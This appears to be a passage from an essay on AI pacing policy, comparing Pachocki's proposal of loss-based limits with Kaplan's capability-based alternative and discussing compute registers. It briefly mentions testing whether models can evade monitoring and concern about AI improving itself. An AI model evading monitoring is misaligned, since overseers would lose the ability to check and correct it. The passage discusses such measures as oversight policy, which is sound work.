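Pachocki argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. He published results for 13 OpenAI models to start the process.

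A register of clusters would probably miss improvements in training methods, because it would record only chips. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. More chips, better methods or both could explain the change. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally, therefore called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

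The data have limits, however. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company admits the set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the score. Other companies use different data and tokens, so nobody can compare their figures directly with OpenAI's.

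Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for good answers, and much recent progress has come from that stage.

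Faisal gives Kaplan's main examples. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

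Kaplan also expects companies to adapt to a limit, perhaps by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which might make the models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results.

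His examples are a convincing argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Both scientists want companies to share data, and both accept that one number can't describe a model. They disagree about how much weight to give loss, and Kaplan's table is a good reason not to give it too much.

Computing power is a better measure than loss in one respect, because a count of all training operations would include the reinforcement learning that separated o3 from GPT-4o. An inspector can also count chips before a company trains anything, while perplexity and capability scores require a trained model. The company usually runs those tests itself, on data that outsiders can't see. A register would be most useful to a regulator as an early indication of which companies could train a powerful model, and as a check on the training totals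 they report.

A register would do little to confirm that a company had slowed down. In late November 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Anthropic's chips stayed in their racks, so an inventory taken during those six weeks would have shown no change.
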